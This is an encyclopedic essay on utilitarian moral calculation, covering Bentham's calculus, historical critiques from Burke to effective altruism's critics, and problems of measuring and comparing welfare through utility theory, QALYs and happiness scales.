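# Can good outcomes be measured and maximised safely? Uncertainty about moral calculation and the critique of utilitarian optimisation

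## How a moral calculation works and where it can go wrong

Utilitarianism is the best-known version of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. For a utilitarian, the consequences that matter are gains and losses of welfare (also called "well-being"), meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting every person affected. Governments borrow this method when they weigh the costs of a road or a medicine against its benefits. People have questioned whether anyone can do such a sum properly, and whether it is safe to act on the answer, for nearly as long as the theory has existed.

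Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists say it is pleasure and freedom from pain, preference utilitarians say it is getting what one wants, and others say it is a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that improve a life whether or not they bring pleasure. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, were hedonists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides their theory into eleven claims, including that values add up, that the total matters rather than the average, and that equal benefits count equally whoever gets them. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a critic can reject one and keep the rest.

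Utilitarian calculations use a utility function and expected value. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. These numbers may measure welfare or only represent somebody's preferences, but a utilitarian sum needs numbers that measure welfare. Expected value accounts for risk by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, an action with a one-in-four chance of saving 100 lives, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 25 lives.

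### Bentham's calculus

The first full statement of the procedure is in Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham was an English jurist who wanted to rebuild the criminal law, and in the fourth chapter he explains how a legislator should weigh the pleasures and pains that an act causes. Later writers call this the felicific calculus, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) Bentham never used the name. He lists seven dimensions:

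- intensity;
- duration;
- certainty or uncertainty;
- propinquity or remoteness, that is, how soon the feeling comes;
- fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind follow;
- purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind do not follow;
- extent, the number of people whom it affects.

He adds that, strictly speaking, fecundity and purity belong to the act and not to the pleasure. An assessor starts with one of the people whom the act most immediately affects. The assessor values each pleasure and pain that the act first produces for that person, then each later one, and strikes a balance. The assessor does the same for everyone else affected, then compares the total of the good balances with the total of the bad ones.

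Bentham's chapter already contains most of the modern method. His criterion of certainty anticipates expected value, and his criterion of extent introduces addition across people. But the chapter does not say how much extra duration makes up for a given loss of intensity. Bentham knew that this was awkward. *Bentham on Mensuration* (Quinn, 2013) cites a manuscript in which he remarks that money, unlike pleasure and pain, divides into parts that one can count.

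Bentham defended the calculus by arguing that people already reckon this way. A buyer of land pays more for a longer tenure, a surer title and earlier possession. But Bentham concedes in the same paragraph that the buyer never thinks about the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring, since that depends on how each owner uses it. His example therefore supports his claim for duration, certainty and nearness, but not for intensity, which is probably the hardest of the seven factors to observe.

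Francis Hutcheson had already applied algebra to morals in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He held that the best action procures the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, and warned that an immense evil to a few could outweigh a small good to many. But his formulas mostly rate the person acting rather than the action. Benevolence equals the public good a person produces divided by their ability to produce it (B = M/A), so a weak person who does a little good may score as high as a powerful one who does a lot. Hutcheson cut the mathematics from the fourth edition because it "appear'd useless" and some readers disliked it.

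### Two health programmes, in five steps

Suppose a town's health authority can pay for one new programme next year. It could fund a chronic pain clinic that would treat 1,000 people or a depression service with room for 400.

1. *Measure each person's welfare.* The authority asks patients to rate how their lives are going from 0 to 10. The pain patients answer 6 and would answer 8 after a successful treatment. The depressed patients answer 2 and would answer 5.
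2. *Compare and add across people.* The authority treats a point as the same amount of welfare whoever reports it. If it works, then, the clinic is worth 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 points and the depression service 400 × 3 = 1,200.
3. *Settle on an objective.* The authority decides to maximise the expected total of points gained over the year.
4. *Predict the effects of each option.* The pain treatment is new. The staff think it has a 70 per cent chance of working as it did in the trial, and that otherwise it will do nothing. For the depression service, which uses an established therapy, they put the chance at 90 per cent.
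5. *Choose the maximum.* The clinic has an expected value of 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400 points, and the depression service 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080. The authority builds the clinic.

Any one of three different mistakes could eliminate the margin, even though it looks comfortable at about 30 per cent.

### Three ways to get the wrong answer

Measurement can go wrong even if the objective is right and the predictions are sound, including predictions of how patients will answer the questionnaire. Depressed patients and pain patients may use the scale differently. Someone who has spent years near the bottom might describe an enormous improvement as three points. If a depressed patient's point is worth *k* of a pain patient's points, the depression service scores 1,080 × *k*, compared with 1,400 for the clinic. The service overtakes the clinic once *k* passes about 1.3, and if *k* is 1.5, it scores 1,620.

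The questionnaire does not reveal *k*, and neither do people's choices, at least not directly. A person's choice between two goods shows which one that person wants more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism explains that this test does not work for comparisons between two people, because each may choose differently in the conflicts that were supposed to settle the comparison. Philosophers have proposed many solutions to this problem, and critics have attacked all of them.

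Suppose that *k* is exactly 1 and everybody knows it. The objective can still be mis-specified, meaning that the stated goal ranks some outcomes differently from the true one. Perhaps the town really cares more, or ought to care more, about helping people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. The depressed patients start at 2 and the pain patients at 6. If a point gained by the depressed patients matters one and a half times as much, the depression service again scores 1,620 and wins.

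The arithmetic is identical to that of the measurement failure, so nobody could tell the two mistakes apart from the final figures. But they need different remedies. A better instrument would fix the measurement failure but not this mistake, because here the authority was right about the patients' gains.

An objective can also be wrong by utilitarian standards. The authority counted only one year of benefits. If relief from depression lasts two years at the same strength and relief from pain lasts one, a utilitarian should give the depression service 2,160 points, but the authority counted only the first year's 1,080. The authority might also start paying its clinics by their questionnaire scores. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, would then apply.

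In the last case, the scale and the goal stay the same and only the prediction is wrong. If a quarter of the pain patients never turn up, the clinic is worth 0.7 × 750 × 2 = 1,050 points, just less than the depression service. The clinic loses its lead if fewer than 772 patients attend.

| What is wrong | Pain clinic | Depression service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,400 | 1,080 |
| Measurement: a depressed patient's point holds 1.5 times the welfare | 1,400 | 1,620 |
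| Objective: gains to the worse off matter 1.5 times as much | 1,400 | 1,620 |
| Prediction: a quarter of the pain patients stay away | 1,050 | 1,080 |

A bad outcome does not by itself show that anyone miscalculated. The new pain treatment may turn out to do nothing, but the calculation already included a 30 per cent chance of that. Consequentialists disagree about how to judge acts that turn out badly through bad luck. If a woman buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes, killing the teenager, consequentialists who judge acts by their actual consequences have to call the purchase wrong, though blameless, while those who judge by expected or foreseeable consequences can call it right.

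Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a depressed patient's point is worth 1.5, as before, but the depression service has only a 70 per cent chance of working. Its true expected value is then 1,260 points, and the clinic is the better choice after all. The authority would have picked the right programme despite making two errors, so a good decision is weak evidence that the calculation behind it was sound.

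### Doubt about facts, about values and about oneself

A cautious authority might doubt its attendance figures. This is humility about facts, and the usual response is to collect more data or spread the probability over more outcomes.

Humility about values is different, because it can be warranted even when all the facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the case of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but not whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. A government with a perfect forecast of a carbon tax's effects would be in the same position if it could not say how to weigh future people against present ones. The book's default proposal is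 to treat this uncertainty somewhat like risk. The decision-maker considers how strongly each moral theory supports an option, weights that by her confidence in the theory, and chooses the option with the highest total. The book departs from this method where the theories do not supply the numbers it needs.

A third kind of doubt, about the judgment of the person doing the calculation, is harder to put into the sum. The official who came up with the 70 per cent may have campaigned for a pain clinic for ten years. She may have misread the trial or dropped a zero. Lowering the figure to 60 per cent to allow for this is reasonable, but the official whose judgment is in question also picks the new figure. MacAskill and colleagues mention, but leave aside, two related uncertainties, about which theory of rational choice is correct and which theory of knowledge is correct. Both concern the method,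 and an official could be certain of the method and still apply it badly.

Bentham felt some of this third doubt himself. On Quinn's reading, he thought that moral reasoning always involves inferences with plenty of room for error, and that the legislator has only indirect access to what other people feel. He still calculated, because he thought that giving up calculation meant giving up reason.

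### A false theory and an unsafe method

People who object to utilitarian calculation do not always say whether they are objecting to utilitarianism as a standard of rightness or as a decision procedure. A standard of rightness states what makes an act right. A decision procedure is the method that a person or institution uses to choose.

The first complaint is that the standard is false. The best-known example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, where the killing is assumed to stay secret and the transplants to work. The measurements and predictions are sound, and killing the patient produces the better total, but most people find that abominable. Someone who rejects utilitarianism for this reason would reject it even if calculation were perfect.

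The second complaint is that people who act on such sums will do harm, whatever the true moral standard is. Utilitarians can fully accept this, and some do in reply to the surgeon case, saying that real doctors are never in anything like that situation and should keep to the ordinary rule against cutting up their patients. Conversely, someone can reject utilitarianism as an account of all morality and still think that adding up points is a reasonable way for a health authority to choose between two harmless programmes.

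Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his process before every moral judgment or every law, but he wanted people to keep it in view and thought their judgments would be more exact the closer they came to it. Mill and Sidgwick also denied that people should always aim consciously at the general happiness. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued more generally that the difficulty of applying the theory does not refute it, because that objection treats an account of what makes acts right as a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism compares this to investing. Total return is what makes an investment good, but buying an index fund may still be a better policy than trying to pick the shares with the highest return.

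The defence works well against errors of prediction, because getting the attendance wrong is no reason to think that welfare is the wrong thing to promote. It is less secure against the measurement problem, where much depends on whether *k*, the true rate of exchange between the two patients' points, is unknown or does not exist. If *k* exists but nobody can find it, one programme is still better by the standard, and the authority just cannot tell which. But if *k* does not exist, the standard does not rank the programmes in this case, and a better decision procedure would not change that.

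The defence also has a practical limit. Most consequentialists still use the standard to compare decision procedures and improve them with experience. But the claim that a rule does better than case-by-case calculation is itself a claim about consequences, so anyone who makes it needs some estimate of how much good each would do.

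## Objections to moral calculation from Bentham's time to the present

Bentham published his calculus in 1789, and within a year British writers were arguing about whether anyone should govern by abstract reasoning. Most of the critics since then have been politicians, novelists, economists and social scientists. They worried about how officials and donors would use the calculations, and did not try to refute utilitarianism as a standard of rightness. Some of their objections apply to anyone who calculates, while others apply only to people who know too little about those they are planning for or have too much power over them.

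### A thin picture of human beings

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries, although he had sympathised with the American ones. He argued that the same political principle does good in some circumstances and harm in others, so nobody can tell from the abstract principle alone whether acting on it will help. He would not congratulate the French on their liberty until he knew how it fitted with a disciplined army, a working tax system, secure property, religion and public order. Burke thought that designing a constitution takes a deep knowledge of human nature and of what people need. His complaint that "sophisters, economists, and calculators" had replaced chivalry also suits critics of utilitarianism, though Bentham was not his target.

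A utilitarian can accept most of this. Burke himself asks whether a scheme is "beneficial or noxious to mankind", which is a test of consequences, and a utilitarian can meet his objection by including more of the circumstances in the calculation. Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* (1791) replied more sharply. Burke had written a moving and partly invented account of the attack on Marie Antoinette's bedroom, and Paine said that he "pities the plumage, but forgets the dying bird". Counting everyone equally gives some protection against pitying a queen and overlooking the suffering of ordinary people. The Terror of 1793 and 1794 seemed to confirm Burke's warnings, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that his method was reliable.

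Charles Dickens satirised moral calculation in *Hard Times* (1854). Thomas Gradgrind runs a school on facts alone and is "ready to weigh and measure any parcel of human nature". A teacher there tells a pupil, Sissy Jupe, that only 25 of a town's million inhabitants starved in the streets in one year, and asks what she thinks of the proportion. She thinks it must have been just as hard on those who starved, however many others there were. Asked whether a nation with fifty million pounds is prosperous, she says she would need to know who had the money.

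Her teacher treats both answers as mistakes, but Bentham should have been on her side. His calculus adds up pains, so 25 deaths count the same in a city as in a village, and a utilitarian has good reason to ask who holds the money, since a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. These scenes are about averages and national totals, and the plot comes closer to utilitarianism. When Gradgrind's daughter Louisa receives a proposal from a much older man, her father answers her doubts with the statistics he has on marriages between people of unequal ages, which do not cover what she wants from her life. She accepts the proposal and is miserable.

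John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian educated in the doctrine by his father James Mill, Bentham's ally, made the most damaging version of this complaint. In *Bentham* (1838), he praises Bentham's method of breaking every question into parts before trying to answer it, but he argues that the method only organises what the thinker already knows. A legislator needs some picture of what moves people and what is good for them. If that picture leaves something out, the conclusions will fail wherever that thing matters, however careful the reasoning.

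Bentham's table of human motives lists conscience only as another name for the love of reputation, and it omits the sense of honour, the love of beauty and the wish to improve one's own character. Mill blamed these omissions partly on Bentham's life, which had been healthy, quiet and free of dejection into his eighties, and partly on his contempt for other thinkers. Bentham dismissed traditional moral language as "vague generalities", but Mill believed that it contained the unanalysed experience of the whole human race. As a result, Bentham's philosophy could be used to organise courts, evidence and legal codes, but it gave no guidance on laws that would change people's characters.

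This is mostly a criticism of Bentham himself. Someone with wider experience, and more respect for other people's experience, could correct the list of motives, and Mill still held that making morality "a matter of reason and calculation" is essential to moral philosophy. But one of his arguments applies to anyone who calculates. Happiness is so complex, Mill argued, that people who estimate an act's effect on it directly usually give most weight to the effects that are easiest to point to, which may not be the largest. He recommended pursuing happiness through secondary ends, on which people agree much more than on first principles, and appealing to happiness itself only when those ends conflict.

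### Conclusions deduced from a few axioms

James Mill had already provoked a dispute about how a utilitarian should predict the effects of a policy. His *Essay on Government* (1820) derived a constitution from human nature, in roughly these steps:

1. People who can take what they want from others will do so.
2. Kings and aristocrats are people.
3. Unchecked rulers will therefore plunder their subjects down to bare subsistence and control them by terror.
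4. Frequent elections and short terms give representatives the same interests as the voters, so representative government is the only good kind.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Whig, replied in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829. In *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*, he pointed out that several hundred absolute princes had reigned in Europe in the previous two centuries, and asked whether the third step was true of any of them. James Mill had conceded that experience seemed divided, since the Danes were well governed under an absolute king, and had given this as his reason for relying on deduction. Macaulay thought it absurd to believe a theory because a fact contradicted it.

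Macaulay traced the error in James Mill's essay to its first step, the claim that people act from self-interest. If "self-interest" means whatever a person chooses to pursue, the claim is true but predicts nothing, because nobody knows what people want until they act. If it means money and power, the claim makes predictions but is false, because people also want to be well thought of. Mill himself had written elsewhere that the pain of other people's disapproval could nearly replace every other punishment. Macaulay added that the essay considers only one generation. A constitution that is best for the majority now alive could still be bad for mankind, since each generation can benefit itself at the expense of the next. He recommended replacing deduction with induction, which meant studying history, generalising cautiously and dropping any theory that new facts contradict.

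Macaulay did not always follow this advice. He argued that, on James Mill's principles, a poor majority with the vote would plunder the rich until civilisation collapsed, and added that he knew of no facts that contradicted this conclusion. He said that America should be judged in the twentieth century. By then most rich countries had universal suffrage, and they taxed their wealthy citizens, sometimes heavily, without collapsing.

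The best reply to Macaulay is that every theory simplifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* cites the political theorist Brian Barry, who doubted that Mill's essay oversimplified any more than David Ricardo's economics did. Ricardo's successors refined his ideas, but James Mill had no successors until twentieth-century economists and political scientists modelled voters and politicians as self-interested. J. S. Mill came to think that both his father and Macaulay were wrong. His father had treated politics like geometry, which has no competing causes to add up, and Macaulay had treated it like chemistry, where only experiment shows what a mixture will do. J. S. Mill thought politics was more like mechanics, where one works out the effect of each cause and then combines the effects, and that his father had left out most of the causes.

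Macaulay objected to predictions that rest on untested deduction. His objection applies to anyone who trusts such predictions, utilitarian or not, and it gives no reason to stop adding up welfare once the predictions have been tested.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Testing does not help if the person doing the calculation cannot get the facts. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that this is why a central planner, however clever or well-meaning, cannot work out how to allocate resources well. The planner would have to know what everybody wants and what resources everybody has. Much of this is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Only the people on the spot have it, and it is often out of date before they could report it. Statistics do not solve the problem, because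 compiling them means lumping together things that differ in the ways that matter.

Prices can partly take the place of a single calculator. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, without having to know why the price rose. Hayek's objection would apply to any single calculator, but not to millions of people calculating about their own affairs.

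Prices give more weight to the wants of people with more money, and they leave out harm to third parties, such as factory smoke. Somebody has to estimate those effects from outside the market. Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum income and rules on factory smoke, so his argument limits central calculation but does not rule it out. His argument also gives charities a reason to hand out cash, since the recipients know what they lack.

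James C. Scott, a political scientist, extended the point to states in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), arguing that governments simplify because they can manage only what they can see. His opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, mostly Norway spruce, because it was easy to count and sell. The first crop was excellent. But the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile, and later crops did much worse, though the damage took about a century to show clearly.

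Scott thought a simplification became a human disaster only when combined with planners who had enormous confidence in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. On this account, the same map or census can be harmless in one country and lethal in another, so much of the objection concerns who calculates and who can stop them. Scott also conceded that governments need simplified records to track epidemics. He chose mostly failures in order to explain how such schemes go wrong, so his cases cannot show how often central schemes fail. Estimating that would require counting successes too, such as vaccination campaigns and sewers.

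### Plans too large to correct

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, was concerned more with whether planners can learn than with what they know at the start. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) contrasts utopian social engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time. Popper argued that all plans contain mistakes, and that people find them by comparing results with expectations. A utopian plan changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. It also needs a strong central power, which tends to silence the complaints that would have revealed the mistakes. If a piecemeal reform such as a new unemployment insurance scheme goes wrong, the harm is limited and the government can adjust the scheme.

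Popper also wanted reformers to find and reduce the worst suffering, and to leave the pursuit of the greatest happiness to individuals, because people agree much more easily about evils such as hunger than about an ideal society.

Critics of Popper's advice to reform in small steps answer that some evils cannot be removed that way. They argue that institutions may depend on one another, so that changing one alone makes things worse, and that slavery had to be abolished outright rather than adjusted and reviewed. Popper could reply that abolishing slavery attacked a definite evil and did not need a blueprint for everything else. Even so, his advice favours policies whose effects show up quickly, and such policies can fail later, as the German forests did after looking like a success for decades.

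Popper objects to moral calculation by people who cannot be contradicted. The piecemeal reform he favours still needs plenty of measurement, since a government that never counts the unemployed cannot tell whether its insurance scheme is working.

### Prices on lives and nature

Cost-benefit analysis is the modern form of calculation closest to Popper's modest engineering. It takes one proposed rule at a time, converts its effects into money and compares the totals. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, attacked it in *Priceless* (2004). Lives, health and wild places have no market price, so the analyst has to construct one, which involves ethical choices that reasonable people dispute. The final figure does not show those choices, so it looks more objective than it is.

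Analysts usually estimate the value of a life from wages. Suppose workers accept a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an additional $600 a year. Ten thousand such workers receive $6 million for one expected death, so the analyst values a "statistical life" at $6 million. But some of the workers may not know the risk, or may have no other job available. The analyst then applies the figure to people who breathe polluted air and never agreed to any bargain.

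Discounting, or counting future benefits for less than present ones, can matter even more. A rule that prevents 100 deaths thirty years from now counts as preventing about 41 at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and about 13 at 7 per cent. In guidance issued in 2003, the US government told agencies to use both rates, which at least makes the choice visible, but it did not specify which rate is right for lives.

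Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is the best-known defender of the method. Sunstein argues that an agency that refuses to price lives still decides how much to spend on saving them, but in a way nobody can check. Without figures, officials also tend to follow public alarm, which depends more on how vivid a danger is than on how many people it kills.

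Sunstein's own case study partly supports both sides. *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2002) examined a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. On reasonable readings of the science, the rule would prevent between 0 and 112 deaths a year, and its benefits could be worth between $0 and $560 million. This range is strong evidence for Ackerman and Heinzerling's argument that a single net figure would mislead. But the analysis revealed the range, and an official who had never attempted it might have felt quite certain. The charge that analysts hide their choices is strong against those who publish one number, but much weaker against those who publish their assumptions.

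### The same charges against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good they can with their money or time. *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (Rubenstein, 2016) describes two beginnings. In Oxford, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started comparing charities that fight global poverty, and in 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, which asks its members to donate at least a tenth of their income. In the United States, two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the best charities. By 2016 GiveWell estimated that it had directed more than $172 million.

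Supporters argue that charities differ greatly in how much good they do with the same money. In one of MacAskill's examples, $50,000 can either train one guide dog in the United States or pay for surgery to prevent blindness in 500 people in a poor country. Such estimates may be rough, but even a tenfold error would not reverse a gap that large. Rubenstein, a critic, thinks the comparison raises a question every donor should face, though she notes that some researchers doubt the gaps are so large or so easy to measure.

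Her main objection resembles Mill's of 1838. The movement has to compare options to find which does the most good, so it prefers effects it can express in common units, such as quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). Randomised trials can measure what bed nets and cash transfers do for individuals, but they are poor at measuring changes in state capacity or relations between social groups. Charity evaluators have therefore mostly recommended health programmes and cash transfers, and given little attention to political campaigns.

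Rubenstein agrees that if campaigns do more good in the long run, effective altruists can accept the correction and back more long shots. She thinks a deeper problem would remain, because the movement looks at poverty in terms of need and welfare and so misses exploitation and domination. Adding justice to the objective would be coherent, but it would make it harder for the movement to give donors the simple advice that attracts them. She also doesn't assume that campaigning is safer. An American law meant to keep "conflict minerals" from the Congo out of supply chains did little to stop the fighting, according to activists, and made life much worse for the miners.

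Rubenstein worries most about what she calls a hidden curriculum, the lessons that members absorb without anyone intending to teach them. They learn to see themselves as heroic rescuers, to treat doing good as an individual project, to regard anger as out of place, and to decide what would help poor people without asking them. She offers no evidence of how far members have absorbed these lessons. Failing to ask poor people also has a practical drawback, because they may know about the effects that trials miss. This is Hayek's problem on a smaller scale. It concerns who calculates, and an evaluator could consult the people its charities serve and still calculate.

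The philosopher Alice Crary, who wants more drastic change, begins *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) with the movement's bias towards measurable results. Of the eight farmed-animal groups that one animal-charity evaluator recommended in 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term effects than in its estimates of what attempts to change the whole system would achieve. Defenders such as Brian Berkey, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer reply that effective altruists can count collective action too, and should look for better ways to measure it.

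Crary answers that no better measure would be enough. Drawing on Bernard Williams and on Philippa Foot and other women who studied philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War, she argues that people can recognise what matters morally only through a developed sensibility, from inside a situation. On her view, effective altruists try to judge from a neutral standpoint, so they cut themselves off from the values they claim to add up. The right response to a situation is sometimes to increase welfare and sometimes to give people what they are owed, and in the second case it is a mistake to say that the result contains less good. If so, "the most good" is not a quantity that anyone could maximise.

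Of these objections, Crary's is the most clearly aimed at calculation itself, and it depends on the most disputed premise. Many philosophers deny that neutral reflection hides values, and she acknowledges that her opponents' view has long dominated the discipline. Her practical case is also less settled than her conclusion. She grants that better conditions probably reduce the suffering of many animals, and that campaigns for such conditions might either hasten the end of factory farming or help to prolong it. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of campaign needs at least a rough idea of which of these consequences would follow.

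The political scientist Yascha Mounk both criticises and defends effective altruism in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, written less than a year after the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Mounk objects to the movement's advice to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job in order to donate more, because it relies on a 22-year-old idealist keeping the same values after decades among rich colleagues. He also argues that people who believe they are vital to a world-changing cause can talk themselves out of ordinary honesty. Both objections concern the person doing the calculation, and the second becomes more serious as the stakes rise.

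Mounk also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of attempts to help people in the far future. His main example is OpenAI. He says that effective altruists founded it to make AI safe and that it then joined the commercial race. This exaggerates their role, since others founded the company in 2015 and the movement's largest grant-maker gave it $30 million two years later. Still, the grant was meant to improve safety, and the company did become one of the main competitors.

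Mounk still thinks it almost impossible to dispute that fairly affluent people should give generously and think hard about which gifts help people in real need. He relies on calculations that the best charities can save a life for as little as $3,500. To avoid overconfident predictions, he would have donors stay with interventions whose effects they can be reasonably sure of. But these are largely the bed nets and medicines that Rubenstein and Crary say the movement already favours too much. Donors who turn to political change to escape this measurement bias will have to rely on the kind of forecast that Mounk distrusts.

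## Can welfare be measured and compared between people?

The health authority in the earlier example added up points from a questionnaire. Its sum was sound only if a rise from 2 to 5 was one and a half times as large a gain in welfare as a rise from 6 to 8, and only if a point represented as much welfare for a depressed patient as for a patient in chronic pain. Critics have attacked both assumptions. The size of a rise in welfare is hard to define even for one person.

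### Order and distance

Ruth has a bad back and might end up bedridden, housebound or well, each better for her than the one before. An ordinal scale records only this order, so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 100. A cardinal scale also records how the gaps compare. If the right numbers are 0, 6 and 10, then going from bedridden to housebound does Ruth one and a half times as much good as going from housebound to well (6 points against 4). Doubling every number and adding 20 gives 20, 32 and 40, and the ratio of the gaps is still 1.5, just as ratios of temperature differences stay the same when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. Squaring the numbers gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the order but makes going from housebound to well the bigger gain.

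The choice of scale matters once a decision involves risk. If being bedridden scores 0, being housebound 6 and being well 10, staying housebound for certain has a higher expected value (6) than an even chance of being bedridden or well (5). If those scores are squared to 0, 36 and 100, the even chance has the higher expected value (50 compared with 36). Both scales fit Ruth's ranking of the three states, so someone who knows only that ranking cannot tell which expected value to trust.

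Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist, believed that pleasure came in real units. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve, with the area under it giving their total happiness. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he assumed these units were equal for everybody. Counting these steps would produce a cardinal scale, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sees no particular reason to think that such a scale would track what matters. There might be many more steps between two happy states than between two miserable ones, even though most people would call the two differences equally important.

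Economists found that they could explain what people buy without measuring how happy it makes them. A shopper who prefers tea to coffee buys tea, whether we assign the two drinks utilities of 2 and 1 or 200 and 1. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, "utility" came to mean preference rather than happiness, and economists more or less gave up on measuring feelings until interest returned in the 1970s. Without such measurements, they could no longer say some fairly obvious things, such as that £100 does someone more good when they are broke than when they are comfortable.

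### A number from a gamble

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, found a way to recover distances in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They had people rank gambles as well as outcomes. In the usual modern version, the theory makes four assumptions about Ruth's ranking:

- given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness);
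- if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C (transitivity);
- if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity);
- if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each comes with the same chance of the same third thing (independence).

If all four hold, we can assign each outcome a number so that Ruth always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

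We can find Ruth's utilities by setting being bedridden at 0 and being well at 1. Ruth is housebound, and a surgeon offers her an operation that will either cure her or leave her bedridden. She would refuse it at a 70 per cent chance of success, accept it at 90 per cent and be indifferent at 80 per cent. Being housebound therefore has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. We can use this number to predict her other choices. A treatment that gives her an even chance of staying housebound or getting well has a utility of 0.9, so she should prefer it to an operation with an 85 per cent chance of success. But the economist Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s that many people break the independence assumption, because they place a good deal of extra value on certainty.

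Even if Ruth complies perfectly, her 0.8 need not measure welfare. Perhaps being housebound is 0.8 of the way from bedridden to well. Or perhaps it is only 0.64 of the way, and Ruth is cautious about gambling with her health, so that her utility is the square root of her welfare (the square root of 0.64 is 0.8). Both descriptions fit every choice she could make among gambles. Her preferences might also concern something other than her own welfare. For example, she might refuse the operation because her husband needs her at home.

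### Weights for states of health

Health economists use Ruth's kind of gamble, among other methods, to set the weights in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year of full health counts as 1 and death as 0. In a *standard gamble*, the interviewer offers a choice between living in some state of health and taking a treatment that either cures or kills, and varies the odds until the respondent is indifferent. In a *time trade-off*, the respondent chooses between a longer life in that state and a shorter one in full health. Someone indifferent between ten years housebound and seven years in full health gives being housebound a weight of 0.7. The simplest method is a *rating scale*, on which respondents mark a point between the worst and best health they can imagine.

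These methods tend to give different weights for the same state, with the standard gamble usually highest and the rating scale lowest. This is roughly what we would expect if none of them isolates welfare. People who dislike risk will refuse a treatment that might kill them, which raises the weight. Someone who wants to see her grandchildren grow up will give up few years of life for better health, however bad she feels. Marking a point on a line requires no sacrifice, so it may not show how much the respondent would give up to get better.

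Health agencies also value health states without interviewing each patient. In 1993, researchers produced the best-known British set of weights by asking about 3,000 members of the public to value 42 health states by time trade-off. They then used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest of the 243 states that their questionnaire could describe. The worst state got a weight of about −0.6, on a scale where being dead is 0. Most respondents were imagining the states, and patients who live with a condition often rate it less badly than the public does. Officials have used similar weights to rank treatments, most famously in Oregon. When officials add up these weights across patients, they also assume that a year of full health is worth the same to everyone. That may be a fair rule for a public service, but interviews have not established it as a fact about welfare.

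### How to reverse a happiness ranking

Researchers can avoid hypothetical choices by asking people how happy they are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that the answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose ten people in each of two towns answer a survey:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean, scored 1, 2, 3 | Mean, scored 1, 2, 4 |
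| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Barton | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Ashby is happier if the step from "pretty" to "very" is the same size as the step below it, but Barton is happier if the top step is twice as large. The survey gives only the order of the three answers, so it is consistent with both scorings.

Stretching the scores can change the ranking of only some pairs of towns. It works here because Barton has more people at both the top and the bottom. If Barton's other six residents had said "pretty happy", no stretching of the three scores could have put Ashby ahead. But Bond and Lang also point out that people who give the same answer need not be equally happy. Ashby's ten residents might all be near the top of "pretty happy" while Barton's six were near the bottom.

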